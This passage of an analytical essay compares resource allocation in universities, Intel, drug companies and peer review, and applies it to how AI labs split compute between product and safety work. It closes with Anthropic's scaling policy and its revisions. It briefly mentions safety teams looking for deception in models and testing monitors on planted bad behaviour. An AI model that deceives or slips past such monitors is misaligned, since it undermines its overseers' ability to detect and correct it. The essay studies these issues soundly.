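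Neither criterion measured safety. A model can raise advertising revenue or match a rival's test scores without being any harder to misuse, so a safety team at Meta needed someone to add a separate requirement. Zuckerberg said in September 2026 that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. If so, Meta put safety ahead of a product date, whereas in 2020 Zuckerberg had refused to put it ahead of MSI. But he was speaking days after Anthropic's chief executive had called for an industry-wide slowdown, which Zuckerberg implied was unnecessary, and Meta's voluntary delay helped his argument. To judge the delay, an outsider would need to know what the model did in testing, who could have released it anyway, and whether Meta had set the standard before it saw the results.

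## The University of Illinois and Intel: allocation by power and by rule

No AI lab appears to have published records of what its groups asked for and received, but organisational researchers have had better access to other institutions. In the 1970s two of them obtained 13 years of budget figures from the University of Illinois, and a third later studied how the chip maker Intel divided its factories among products. Departments at Illinois competed through committees and reputation, while Intel's managers followed a numerical rule. The resulting division of Intel's factories conflicted with what the company's leaders believed about their business.

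### Twenty-nine departments

In *Organizational Decision Making as a Political Process* (1974), Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik studied how the University of Illinois divided its general funds among 29 departments. Administrators could move this money more freely than restricted funds such as research grants. If the university allocated this money by formula, a department's share should have depended on measures such as how many students it taught. Pfeffer and Salancik tested whether a department's power also mattered.

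Pfeffer and Salancik measured power in two ways. In interviews, they asked each department head to rate the power of every department, including their own, on an eight-point scale, where power meant the ability to bring decisions closer to what the department wanted. They also used archives to count each department's seats on the main university committees. The two measures largely agreed, according to *Some Theoretical Implications of Power, Resource Allocation, and Theories of Action* (Bell, 1985), a dissertation that reprints the main tables. The heads' ratings had a correlation of 0.61 with seats on all the committees and 0.62 with seats on the research board, which awarded grants to faculty, where 1 would be a perfect match.

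Powerful departments received a larger share of the general funds, even after Pfeffer and Salancik allowed for teaching load, national rank and number of faculty. Teaching load also had its own effect, so the university followed something like a formula but departed from it in favour of powerful departments. The more power a department had, the less closely its budget and teaching staff followed its teaching load over the years. Powerful departments that lost students were therefore somewhat better protected from losing money than weak ones.

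Pfeffer and Moore repeated the study on two University of California campuses in 1980 and found that power mattered less than enrolment, but still substantially. Bell reproduces their figures. Among departments with the same enrolment and a similar type of field, an extra percentage point of all committee seats went with about 0.2 of a percentage point more of the budget. An extra percentage point of enrolment went with about 0.5. On a budget of $100 million, those differences would be roughly $200,000 and $500,000.

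### Where the power came from

In a second paper from 1974, Salancik and Pfeffer asked what made a department powerful. The best predictor was outside money, measured as the share of a department's faculty supported by restricted funds, which had a correlation of 0.76 with the department's rated power. The correlation was 0.66 for national rank and 0.62 for the number of graduate students, but only 0.14 for undergraduate teaching.

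When asked what budgets should depend on, the department heads ranked graduate students first, undergraduates second and outside grants fifth out of six. But Bell points out that departments with large grants could offer more fellowships and so attract more graduate students. He suspects that these departments had persuaded the others to accept a criterion on which they did well. That is speculation, but a criterion everybody accepts can still be the product of earlier bargaining.

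Salancik and Pfeffer, in *Who Gets Power--and How They Hold onto It*, later defended this kind of politics. They argued that political power is one of the few mechanisms that align an organisation with its circumstances, while formal authority, regulations and management information systems tend to shield the organisation from those circumstances. A research university needs grants, so it may be sensible to listen to the departments that win them. By the same argument, product groups would hold power in an AI lab because they bring in revenue. A safety group would have a comparable claim only if customers, investors or regulators made the lab's income depend on its work.

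Salancik and Pfeffer also expected power to count most for resources that were both scarce and critical, meaning important to many departments. They had department heads rank seven resources and analysed four. In the table below, a lower ranking means a more critical resource, and the last column controls for objective measures of each department's claim.

| Resource | Average ranking for criticality | Correlation with rated power | After allowing for objective criteria |
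|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate fellowships | 2.46 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| Research board grants | 3.00 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Summer faculty fellowships | 5.36 | 0.15 | −0.60 |
| Appointments to the Center for Advanced Study | 5.75 | 0.36 | 0.18 |

The third column supports their prediction better than the last column, where the correlation of 0.25 is weak for a sample of 29. The evidence looks much stronger when power is measured by seats on the research board, which correlated at 0.90 with graduate fellowships. But the board made some of these allocations itself, so that figure partly reflects the advantage of having a seat on it.

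The −0.60 is curious because it means that departments their peers rated as powerful received fewer summer fellowships than the objective criteria would predict. Perhaps the powerful departments did not much want these fellowships and let weaker departments have them as a side payment.

### Lean years at Minnesota

If power counts most when resources are scarce, it should count more in bad years than in good ones. *University Budgets and Organizational Decision Making* (Hills and Mahoney, 1978) tested this on 30 departments and schools at the University of Minnesota between 1964 and 1975. It looked at the part of each year's budget increase that the university could distribute as it chose.

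When state funding grew well, the best predictors of an increase in a unit's budget were the size of its previous budget and its teaching load. In the lean years from 1971 to 1974, teaching load no longer had a clear effect. The strongest predictor was whether a unit had an external advisory board, a group of outsiders who could speak up for it. Having a board had a weight of 0.41 in the statistical model for the lean years, compared with 0.14 for the good ones. In both periods, the models explained only about a quarter of the variation.

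Committee seats, which had mattered so much at Illinois, did not help at Minnesota. They had no clear effect in lean years and were associated with slightly smaller increases in good years, probably because the Minnesota committees could recommend policy on resources but did not allocate them. Google DeepMind's safety councils look more like those committees than like the Illinois research board.

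### Arguing for a favourable test

A department that cannot change its teaching load can still argue against allocating resources by teaching load. In 1977 Pfeffer and Salancik published a study of departments at a large state university. Departments whose heads pressed for criteria that favoured them tended to get more of the resources allocated by committees of department representatives. Pressing for such criteria helped powerful departments more, and it had a greater effect on resources that were less critical and less scarce. Knowing who held influence in the university mainly helped the less powerful departments.

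In the general funds, which administrators allocated, however, departments that argued for a favourable criterion tended to receive smaller allocations, especially if they were powerful. Administrators may have discounted such obviously self-serving arguments. Or departments may have argued hardest when they already expected a cut, in which case arguing did not reduce their allocation.

OpenAI's ranking of research projects by two senior leaders is closer to the administrators' method than to a vote among representatives. A safety team there might gain little by insisting that projects be judged on safety, and more by learning whose support the two leaders need. One study of professors is weak evidence about an AI lab, but it does suggest that the same argument can work with one kind of decision-maker and fail with another.

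### How far to trust the university studies

These studies found correlations, but power at a university is partly the result of past budgets. A department that receives more money hires more professors, who fill more committee seats and win more grants, which helps it receive more money. Pfeffer and Salancik's control for the number of faculty removes only part of this loop. The interviews have a related problem, because a department head may rate physics as powerful after watching it win money for ten years. Salancik and Pfeffer expected such loops. *Job Evaluation Outcomes*, a later study of power inside organisations, quotes them as writing that all who have power use it "to enhance their own survival through control of scarce critical resources".

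Laboratory sciences usually cost more per student to teach than English, and they also win the largest grants. Some of the apparent effect of power at Illinois could therefore reflect the cost of equipment, which the controls for teaching load, rank and staff numbers would not fully capture.

Studies at Minnesota, California and Stanford also found that power affected budgets, though all of these were large research universities. Chaffee's study of 38 Stanford departments over ten years, which Bell summarises, found that power had less influence there than at Illinois. Stanford's provost, its chief academic officer, judged requests against explicit criteria and stated goals. This fits the idea that written criteria weaken the effect of power, although the two universities differed in many other ways. Bell adds that the provost needed considerable personal authority and persuasion to get people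 to accept the criteria at all.

### Intel's wafers

Intel went further than Stanford and used a single number to make most of its production decisions. The company introduced its first dynamic random access memory (DRAM) chip in 1970. DRAMs hold the data a computer is working on, and they were Intel's main early success. Intel later built a second business in microprocessors, the chips that carry out a computer's instructions. The same factories could make both.

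Chip factories process wafers, thin discs of silicon that each hold many chips. A factory can process only so many a week, and building another takes years. Intel's rule was to maximise the margin per wafer, which is the difference between what the chips on a wafer sold for and what they cost to make. When capacity was short, Intel gave it to the product with the highest margin per wafer.

Suppose, for example, that a factory can process 1,000 wafers a week. A processor wafer holds 100 chips with a margin of $10 each, so it earns $1,000. A memory wafer holds 200 chips that cost $4 each. While memory chips sell for $10, a memory wafer earns $1,200, so planners fill memory orders first. If competitors push the price down to $5, a memory wafer earns $200, and the planners fill every processor order before they make any memory. With orders for 700 processor wafers, memory gets the remaining 300.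 When processor orders rise to 900, it gets 100. Most of the factory's capacity has then shifted from memory to processors, although nobody has proposed leaving the memory business.

Robert Burgelman, a professor at Stanford's business school, found something similar at Intel. His field study of the company, *Intraorganizational Ecology of Strategy Making and Organizational Adaptation* (1991), distinguishes projects that carry out top management's strategy from projects that start lower down and fall outside it. Microprocessors grew in importance as the second kind of project. By Burgelman's account, middle managers in effect took Intel out of the DRAM market in 1983 and 1984 by giving factory capacity to microprocessors.

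At the end of 1984, top management still had to decide whether to leave DRAM, according to Burgelman's teaching case *Intel Corporation (A) The DRAM Decision* (2005). A companion case, *Intel Corporation (C) Strategy for the 1990's* (1991), dates the decision to 1985 and notes that Intel had historically seen itself as "the DRAM company". Gordon Moore and Andy Grove, who led Intel, then endorsed what the planners had already largely done.

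By then, Intel's share of the DRAM market had fallen from 83 percent to 1.3 percent over ten years, according to *Exploring Strategy*, a textbook by Johnson, Whittington and Scholes. The rule did not cause most of this fall. Rumelt explains in *Intel's Fall From Grace* that Japanese producers had more automated factories and tighter process control, which reduced defects and the cost per chip. Competition cut the margin on memory, and under the rule a lower margin meant fewer wafers. Rumelt also thinks the exit was easier because the microprocessor business was profitable and growing. Without that business, Intel would have had no better use for the capacity under the same rule.

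Even so, the Intel case is better evidence than any from the AI labs that a stated criterion changed a result. Intel's executives thought of it as a memory company, and they would presumably have protected memory if they had divided the wafers by judgement. They accepted the rule before they knew where it would lead and kept it as the results came in.

There are reasons for caution about the story. Burgelman later wrote about it with Grove, who had an interest in how people remembered the decision, although a version in which the planners were ahead of the chief executives does little to flatter him. Intel's move to microprocessors is famous partly because it succeeded. A company that followed the same rule out of a business that later recovered would be taught less often as a case. A rule based on current margins also disadvantages new products that do not yet earn much. According to later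 work on Burgelman's theory, new ventures survive by escaping the official rule, as senior managers steer money to them while they are small.

### Why the research money stayed

Intel did not apply the rule to research and development. As its factories made fewer memory chips, the company kept spending a large share of its research budget on future versions of them.

A planner could calculate the margin on a wafer within weeks of making it, but a memory research project might become profitable in three years or never. Nobody could compare it with a processor project on a common scale, so managers had to use judgement, and memory had enormous standing at Intel. Commoncog, a business website, reproduces an insider's recollection that "Intel still stood for memories; conversely, memories meant (usually) Intel." Warnings came from people with less standing. The Stanford Graduate School of Business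 (1996) reports that the earliest hints came from managers returning from Japan, who felt that people there had treated them with derision.

Standing may not be the whole explanation. A company that has fallen behind needs research to catch up, and what engineers learn from making one kind of chip can help them make another. Some of the spending could have been a reasonable bet that failed. But the researchers never had to show it was a better bet than the alternatives, whereas memory production had to compete for wafers every time capacity ran short.

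### Compute as factory capacity

Compute resembles Intel's wafers. A lab cannot quickly get more of it, and the same chips can often serve customers one week and run experiments the next. Managers can also count compute in a common unit, such as an hour on one H100, as Intel counted wafers.

A lab could apply Intel's rule almost exactly to the chips that serve customers. If an hour of compute earns a margin of $3 from business customers and $1 from a video app, the lab would serve the business customers first. OpenAI's decision to close Sora looks somewhat similar, although its stated reasons were partly technical.

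Applying the rule to the whole lab would be ruinous, because research earns nothing this month and would get no chips as long as paying customers wanted them all. No leading lab does this. Google, for example, says it gives up cloud revenue so that DeepMind has enough compute. Labs therefore have to put some value on research, and the comparison with factory capacity starts to fail here.

Suppose an hour of compute earns $1 from customers, and a capability group claims that an hour of its research will eventually be worth $1.50 in better products. Under a margin rule, the group would get compute before customers, even if its research is really worth $0.80 an hour and customers should come first. Intel's memory group could not exaggerate the price of its chips, because customers set it, but a lab has no such outside check on the value of an experiment.

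Capability research does have some quick substitutes for a price. A team can often show within weeks that a new method gets a higher test score from the same compute. These scores are imperfect, but managers can compare them.

Safety research is harder to value because its main benefit is preventing harm that may be years away and would fall largely on people outside the lab. If a team uses 1,000 chips to look for deception in a model and finds none, managers cannot easily tell whether the model is not deceptive or the method is poor. Because nobody pays for safety research by the hour, it would enter the calculation in the example above at $0 an hour and rank below everything else, however valuable it was.

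Some safety work can produce numbers quickly. A team might plant 100 examples of bad behaviour and count how many its monitoring system catches. If a lab rewarded safety teams for such results, the teams would probably do more of this work and spend less time on problems that nobody yet knows how to measure.

The university studies suggest that allocation depends on power when there is no agreed measure, especially when resources are tight. In the California study, fields whose scholars agreed more about theory and method won more grants, and they received larger budgets even after Pfeffer and Moore allowed for enrolment and committee seats. Pfeffer (1993) argued in *Barriers to the Advance of Organizational Science* that this advantage reinforces itself, because agreement helps a field obtain resources and the resources help it develop further.

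Capability researchers broadly agree on what counts as progress, because they can check whether a model solves more problems than the last one. Safety researchers still disagree about which dangers matter most and what would count as evidence that a model is safe. If Pfeffer is right, they will get less compute because of that disagreement, and so will take longer to resolve it.

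## SmithKline Beecham and AstraZeneca: shared tests for research proposals

Drug companies, like AI labs, have to judge the value of research long before it produces results. Most projects fail, and the successful ones take years. According to the trade magazine Pharmaceutical Executive, when a drug company sets no company-wide priorities, department heads set priorities themselves by deciding which projects get staff.

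SmithKline Beecham and AstraZeneca each tried to judge their projects by shared tests. To measure the benefit of this, SmithKline Beecham estimated what its projects were worth, while AstraZeneca counted how many of its drugs got through clinical trials.

### Several budgets for each drug

In 1993 SmithKline Beecham began experimenting with ways to take the politics out of funding drug development. Sharpe and Keelin (1998), in *How SmithKline-Beecham Makes Better Resource-Allocation Decisions*, explain that the information executives needed came largely from project champions who were competing for money. They write that in most companies a champion develops a single plan, so executives have little to compare it with except the champion's account of what would happen if they cut it.

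SmithKline Beecham asked each team for its current plan, a plan for using more money, a plan for working with less, and a plan for stopping the project while saving as much of its value as possible. Colleagues from outside the team questioned the plans and the assumptions behind them.

Analysts then valued every plan by the same method, a decision tree, which sets out the stages a drug has to pass, the chance of passing each one and what the company would earn at the end. A plan that costs $50 million and has a 25 percent chance of producing a drug worth $1 billion has an expected value, after costs, of $200 million. If the team claims a 35 percent chance, the value rises to $300 million, so it was worth debating the inputs. According to R&D Today, a website about research management, each project received an upper and a lower valuation, and the selection panel debated these until everyone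 was content.

The company divided the money only after the panel had settled the valuations. An internal consultancy group, independent of the projects, put together a portfolio and presented it to the panel. This order let the panel's members discuss the portfolio without reopening the valuations.

An invented example shows why it helps to have several plans. A company has $80 million to spend on two projects, and either could produce a drug worth $1 billion.

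| Plan | Cost | Chance of success | Expected value after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project A, full | $50 million | 25% | $200 million |
| Project A, reduced | $30 million | 20% | $170 million |
| Project B, full | $50 million | 24% | $190 million |
| Project B, reduced | $30 million | 13% | $100 million |

If each team submits only its full plan, the company can afford just one, and its best choice is A, worth $200 million. If each team also submits a reduced plan, the company can fund A fully and B at the reduced level, worth $300 million in total, or B fully and A at the reduced level, worth $360 million. The second combination is best even though it cuts the project that looked stronger, because A loses little from the cut and B gains a lot from the extra money.

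HSTalks' *Using decision analysis to optimise R&D investment*, a lecture on the case, gives the example of a project leader who objects that a cut will cost the company $10 million in value. The decision-makers can agree, and point out that the same money would produce $15 million in another project. They can make this comparison only because they have valued both projects in the same unit.

Choosing the projects together may also avoid a bias that comes from considering them one at a time. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Better Ways to Green-Light New Projects* reports that at one professional services firm, funding one project made the firm unlikely to fund the next.

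### What the $2.6 billion measured

*Making R&D Portfolio Management More Effective* (2013) cites a $2.6 billion increase in the expected value of the company's drug portfolio, from an effort that cost several million dollars. R&D Today adds that people accepted the process as fair and that the new portfolio was expected to earn three times the return on assets. The company later raised its spending on drug development, which suggests that executives believed the figures. The extra money also made the process easier to accept, since fewer teams had to lose funding for others to gain it.

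But the $2.6 billion was the difference between two sets of estimates, and the company had not earned it. If teams overstated their chances of success, the gain was overstated too. Even when estimates are honest, a company that picks the projects with the highest estimates will tend to pick those it has overestimated. A second valuation of the same portfolio a year later would probably have been lower.

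The people who reported the gain also had a stake in it. Sharpe and Keelin took part in the process they described. EVERSANA, a consultancy that repeats the $2.6 billion figure, says one of its executives helped publish their article and the same team later worked with most large drug companies. *Making R&D Portfolio Management More Effective* favours such methods but concedes it is very hard to prove that they improve a company's results.

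SmithKline Beecham merged with Glaxo Wellcome in 2000 to form GlaxoSmithKline. Its chief executive, Jean-Pierre Garnier, later acknowledged that both firms had been stumbling in drug development at the time, according to a press article quoted in Isegoria's *Bureaucracy Buster?* (2006). This makes it harder to believe that the new process was a great success, but drugs take so long to develop that few projects funded under it could have reached the market by then. The article was also about Garnier's own reorganisation of research, which looked more necessary if the old arrangements had failed.

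The case is better evidence that a stated criterion can change which projects get money than that the criterion picked the right drugs. Managers committed to a valuation method before they saw the portfolio it would produce, and then moved money between projects. But the method valued drugs by what they would earn the company, so, like Intel's margin rule, it would have put almost no value on work that mostly benefited outsiders.

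### AstraZeneca's five tests

AstraZeneca's scientists reviewed the company's small-molecule projects, which develop conventional chemical drugs, from 2005 to 2010. R&D Today describes how they used the review to identify what most often separated successful projects from failed ones. The company introduced the resulting "5R framework", named after five things a project has to get right, in 2011 and published the review in 2014.

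| Test | What the project team has to show |
|---|---|
| Right target | Good evidence that the molecule or process the drug acts on plays a part in the disease |
| Right tissue | Enough of the drug reaches the part of the body where it has to work |
| Right safety | A wide enough gap between the dose that helps and the dose that harms, and an understanding of the likely side effects |
| Right patient | Which patients are most likely to benefit |
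| Right commercial potential | An advantage over the treatments that will be available when the drug is launched |

The reviewers added a sixth factor, culture. They wanted teams to look for evidence that their own project would fail, and to find it before the expensive trials began.

Four of the tests concern whether the drug will work and for whom, and only one concerns money directly, so a project team could not make its case on sales forecasts alone. Sceptical colleagues could also use the tests to ask a specific question, such as how much of the drug reached the lungs, instead of expressing a general doubt about the project.

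AstraZeneca reported that 19 percent of its drug candidates in 2012–2016 got from selection for development to the end of phase III, up from 4 percent in 2005–2010. Phase III consists of the large trials that usually come before a request for approval. The Pharma Letter's *AstraZeneca boasts of quadrupling of R&D productivity at biotech unit* (2018) points out that the report was written in-house. Even so, the figures are results of real trials, so they are harder to inflate than SmithKline Beecham's expected values.

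Smaller improvements at several stages can produce a jump this large. Few candidates selected in 2012 could have finished phase III by 2016, so the 19 percent presumably combines the success rates of different drugs at different stages. If a candidate has to pass four stages with the same chance of success at each, a 45 percent chance per stage gives an overall rate of 4 percent, and a 66 percent chance gives 19 percent.

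### Other reasons for the improvement

AstraZeneca also cut the number of projects it pursued, which can raise a success rate without producing any more drugs. If a company develops 100 candidates and four succeed, its success rate is 4 percent. If it drops 79 of the failures at the start and develops only the other 21 candidates, the same four successes give a rate of 19 percent. The company saves a great deal of money, which may be what the tests were for, but patients get no more medicines. And if the tests also screened out a fifth drug that would have worked, no one could tell from the success rate.

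The company also changed the diseases it concentrated on. Drugs fail much more often for some diseases than for others, so a company can improve its average success rate by leaving a difficult field. BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) made a related criticism, that AstraZeneca's data covered well-established targets and conventional types of drug. It argued that a better test would be whether the framework helped with new biology.

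There was no randomly chosen control group of projects judged in the old way either, so nobody knows what would have happened without the framework. IQVIA's *A new look at R&D productivity*, a consultancy report, lists Pfizer and Lilly alongside AstraZeneca among companies that reported impressive gains. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from better science or management across the industry, although companies are more likely to publicise a good record than a bad one. BioCentury notes that before the framework, AstraZeneca's late-stage drugs had been failing more often than the industry average, and a company that reforms after an unusually bad period can expect some recovery anyway.

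The framework probably helped, since it addressed the reasons AstraZeneca's own projects had failed. But it is unknown how much of the rise from 4 to 19 percent was due to the framework. Experiments provide better evidence about explicit criteria because they can hold more of the other conditions constant.

### Fixing the criteria before seeing the candidate

In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), psychologists Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen studied how people choose criteria to suit a decision they already favour. In three experiments, participants judged applicants for jobs associated with one sex. For the job of police chief, some participants read about a man and others about a woman, and the applicant was either streetwise or well educated. Participants tended to decide that the job required whatever credentials the man had, rather than seeing the men and women as having different strengths.

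Uhlmann and Cohen then had some participants commit to their hiring criteria before learning the applicant's sex, and the preference for men disappeared in that group. Since the applicants' qualifications had not changed, this is good evidence that the freedom to choose criteria afterwards caused at least part of the bias.

The same thing could happen when managers compare research proposals. An executive can like one project because it is ambitious and another because it is practical, and believe that each is a good reason. The dispute over Timnit Gebru's paper at Google was partly about whether managers had a standard in mind before they objected.

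Participants in the experiment were judging strangers on paper, had no budget or allies to protect, and committed themselves before they had the information that could bias them. Lab executives can rarely do this, because they know which group works on products and which on safety, and they can predict how each will do under a proposed criterion. Written rules may also be for show. Castilla and Benard (2010), who studied merit-based rewards at work, cite many theorists who argue that organisations adopt practices partly for symbolic reasons, and that these practices don't always work as intended.

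### Two committees, one set of instructions

Reviewers with nothing to gain may still disagree about how well a proposal meets criteria fixed in advance. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has tested this twice. In 2014 its program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, chose about a tenth of the 1,678 submitted papers at random and had two separate committees review each one. They re-examined the results in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). In 2021 Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment on a larger scale, without telling the reviewers that a second committee was reading the same paper. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) describes this second experiment.

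| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected from random choices | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.4% | 50.6% |

The committees did better than chance, but about half the accepted papers would have been different with another set of reviewers. In each year, all reviewers had the same instructions and the same form. They rated each paper from 1 to 10, and the form defined each score.

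Some of this disagreement is minor. In 2021 the organisers showed some of the senior reviewers the other committee's reviews and asked why the committees had disagreed. In 48 percent of the replies, they said the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. In other cases one committee had found a mistake, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed. Disagreement fell from 23 to 16 percent when the organisers counted a weak acceptance as consistent with a rejection, and a narrow rejection as consistent with an ordinary acceptance.

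A single score also hides differences in what reviewers care about. In 2014 the instructions listed quality, clarity, originality and significance, but each reviewer decided how to combine them into one number. Cortes and Lawrence estimated that about half of the variation in scores, after adjusting for harsh and generous reviewers, came from opinions other reviewers did not share. They suggested scoring the criteria separately and having the program committee agree on how to combine them. That would remove one source of disagreement, though reviewers could still differ about whether a paper was original.

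Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly without making the right decisions, for example by accepting the papers with the most references. To check whether the 2014 scores predicted anything useful, they counted the papers' citations seven years later. The correlation between scores and citations was 0.05 among accepted papers, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.22 among rejected ones. If citations are a fair measure of a paper's influence, reviewers seem to have been somewhat better at spotting weak papers than at ranking good ones.

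The 2021 results suggest that picking a few winners is especially hard. If NeurIPS had accepted only the papers chosen for talks, one committee would have taken 29 and the other 25, and they would have agreed on three. That disagreement was only 8 percent below what random choice would produce, compared with 35 percent below for all acceptances. A lab that gives large blocks of compute to a handful of projects is making a choice more like the selection of talks. The lab has some advantages over a conference, since its managers know the researchers and can change their minds after a month of results.

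The committees also differed over which papers raised ethical concerns. Reviewers could flag a paper for a separate ethics review, and in 2021 one set of committees flagged 23 of the duplicated papers and the other flagged 22, but both flagged only three of the same papers. Chance alone would have produced an overlap of less than one, so the flags carried some information, but whether a paper received an ethics review depended heavily on who read it. Flagging a conference paper is a much smaller decision than holding back an AI model, but the committees usually disagreed even though the form had a yes-or-no question and referred reviewers to written guidelines.

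There is little sign that the problem has gone away. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) used public scores from ICLR, another machine-learning conference, to simulate second committees for 2017–2025. It estimated disagreement at 20 to 25 percent, with no clear trend. These are exploratory estimates by an independent researcher, and when Huang checked the method against the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, it underestimated how much the committees had disagreed.

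### Experts, outsiders and new ideas

Reviewers can also differ in predictable ways, and adding more of them will not cancel a bias they share. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) describes a real competition for research ideas that the team ran at an American medical school. They received 150 proposals about endocrine disease and recruited 142 researchers to evaluate them. Each researcher scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact, which gave 2,130 scores. The evaluators did not know who had written the proposals or what other evaluators thought.

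Boudreau and colleagues found that evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own field. The most distant evaluators scored a proposal roughly one point higher than the closest ones did. Because the researchers assigned proposals at random, they could attribute this difference to the evaluator's expertise. They think specialists notice more of a proposal's flaws.

This matters for any lab that sends proposals to specialists and compares the scores across fields. If safety experts judge safety proposals while a mixed panel judges product proposals, the safety proposals might score a point lower simply because their reviewers know more. SmithKline Beecham's shared valuation method would not remove this difference if the people estimating the chances of success differed in expertise.

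Highly novel proposals also scored lower. To measure novelty, Boudreau and colleagues described each proposal with standard medical keywords and calculated what share of the keyword pairs had never appeared together in published literature. In a simple linear estimate, the most novel proposal scored 2.67 points below the least novel one. But the penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth of proposals. Among less novel proposals, a little more novelty went with a higher score.

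The evidence on novelty is weaker than the evidence on expertise. It comes from the 689 scores for which the team had enough information about the authors, and researchers cannot randomly assign novelty to proposals. The analysis controlled for factors including the authors' publication records and the proposal's subject and length, but Boudreau and colleagues could not rule out that the most novel ideas were worse on average. If they were not, a panel that funded the highest-scoring proposals would have rejected good ideas for being unfamiliar, even though all the evaluators answered the same question on the same scale.

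### Choosing the weight

When proposals have different kinds of benefit, somebody also has to decide how much each kind counts. Suppose an AI lab scores proposals from 0 to 10 on revenue and on how much they reduce risk. A product proposal scores 9 on revenue and 1 on risk reduction, while a safety proposal scores 3 and 8. The lab gives risk reduction a weight *w* between 0 and 1, and gives revenue the remaining 1 − *w*. The totals are:

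Product: 9(1 − *w*) + 1*w* = 9 − 8*w*

Safety: 3(1 − *w*) + 8*w* = 3 + 5*w*

The two scores are equal when 6 = 13*w*, so *w* = 6/13, about 0.46. At *w* = 0.4, the product proposal wins 5.8 to 5.0. At *w* = 0.5, the safety proposal wins 5.5 to 5.0. Even if everyone scores both proposals honestly and applies the same formula, whoever sets *w* decides the ranking.

Disagreement among reviewers makes the result less certain. If another panel gives the safety proposal 6 for risk reduction instead of 8, its total at a weight of 0.5 falls to 4.5, and the product proposal wins. A two-point difference would not be unusual, since scores in the medical school competition had a standard deviation of 2.6. The product group could also persuade reviewers to raise its own risk reduction score from 1 to 2, and the safety proposal would then need a weight above 0.5 to win.

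Setting *w* before the proposals arrive would stop an executive from adjusting it to rescue a favourite. The choice of weight still would not be neutral, because everyone can guess that product proposals will do well on revenue. The groups would therefore argue about the weight, as the university departments argued for criteria that suited them. Announcing the weight would at least let the losing group check the decision. If the lab published a weight of 0.5 and then funded a proposal that scored 5.0 over one that scored 5.5, someone would have to explain why.

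A lab could also stop adding the two scores and let safety proposals compete only with one another for a separate budget. Reviewers would no longer have to compare revenue with risk, but executives would have to make much the same comparison when they set the size of the safety budget.

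## Anthropic: from a pledge to pause to a delayed training run

Anthropic was started by a group that had kept losing arguments over OpenAI's priorities. Its seven founders quit OpenAI in 2020, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, and set up the company the following year. They said they wanted to build a safety-first company from the ground up, Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reported in 2023. OpenAI declined to comment for that article, so this explanation of the split comes only from the people who left.

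Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, had helped lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, two of OpenAI's early language models, so the founders were not simply safety researchers who had lost out to capability researchers. Karen Hao writes in *Empire of AI* that he wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a supercomputer that Microsoft was about to deliver, while some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually. The caution he proposed applied only to the model's release. Anthropic's founders kept to a similar view, that a lab had to build advanced models of its own to lead on safety.

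Anthropic's founders ended their dispute with OpenAI's other leaders by leaving, but they still had to bargain for money and chips. Google and Amazon are now Anthropic's shareholders, suppliers and resellers, as Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports. The company has also grown to about 5,300 employees, and its safety researchers now compete with its product and capability groups.

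Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a separate company can change its rivals in a way that an internal faction cannot. He calls this the "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few recruits have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If he is right, the practice becomes something every lab has to offer to attract researchers.

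The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but worries that candidates may exaggerate how much they care about a practice to fit in at Anthropic. The strategy works best for a company at the front of the field, and Amodei concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz's larger objection is that, in his view, Anthropic's standards are too low to justify drawing other labs into a faster race.

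### A rule written before the models

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). It was the first safety framework, a lab's published rules on what safeguards a model needs at a given level of capability. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025) explains how the policy worked. Anthropic would test each model for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and use the results to assign it an AI Safety Level (ASL). Higher levels required stronger safeguards, and Anthropic would not release a model until it had the safeguards for that model's level. It also pledged to pause development if its safeguards fell behind.

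This rule was an explicit criterion of the kind Milgrom and Roberts recommended for reducing lobbying. A product manager could not use customer demand to argue for releasing a dangerous model early. Nobody had to decide how much revenue a given reduction in risk was worth, either.

But Anthropic ran the tests, decided which level a model had reached and could rewrite the policy. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model to trigger the company's ASL-3 protections, after evaluators found that it might help novices build biological weapons. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist and a co-founder, told Time that the company's modelling suggested someone might be able to use the model to make something like COVID. The criterion therefore seems to have changed the model's safeguards, although it did not stop the release.

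Anthropic had also promised in 2023 to define ASL-4, the next level up, by the time it reached ASL-3. The definition was to include both the capabilities that would place a model at that level and tests to give early warning of them. Obsolete found that the policy in force in May 2025 contained general capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed warning tests. A company spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision that had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic had discussed the change in a document comparing the two versions but had not mentioned it explicitly in its main list of revisions.

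Anthropic made this change in October 2024, seven months before it released Opus 4. But unlike the participants in Uhlmann and Cohen's hiring experiments, Anthropic's managers could change their criteria later, and when they did, they knew much more than in 2023 about what their next models might be able to do.

### What version 3.0 removed

Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 on February 24, 2026. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, to avoid slowing down. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports, in which Anthropic describes its safety plans and the dangers of its models.

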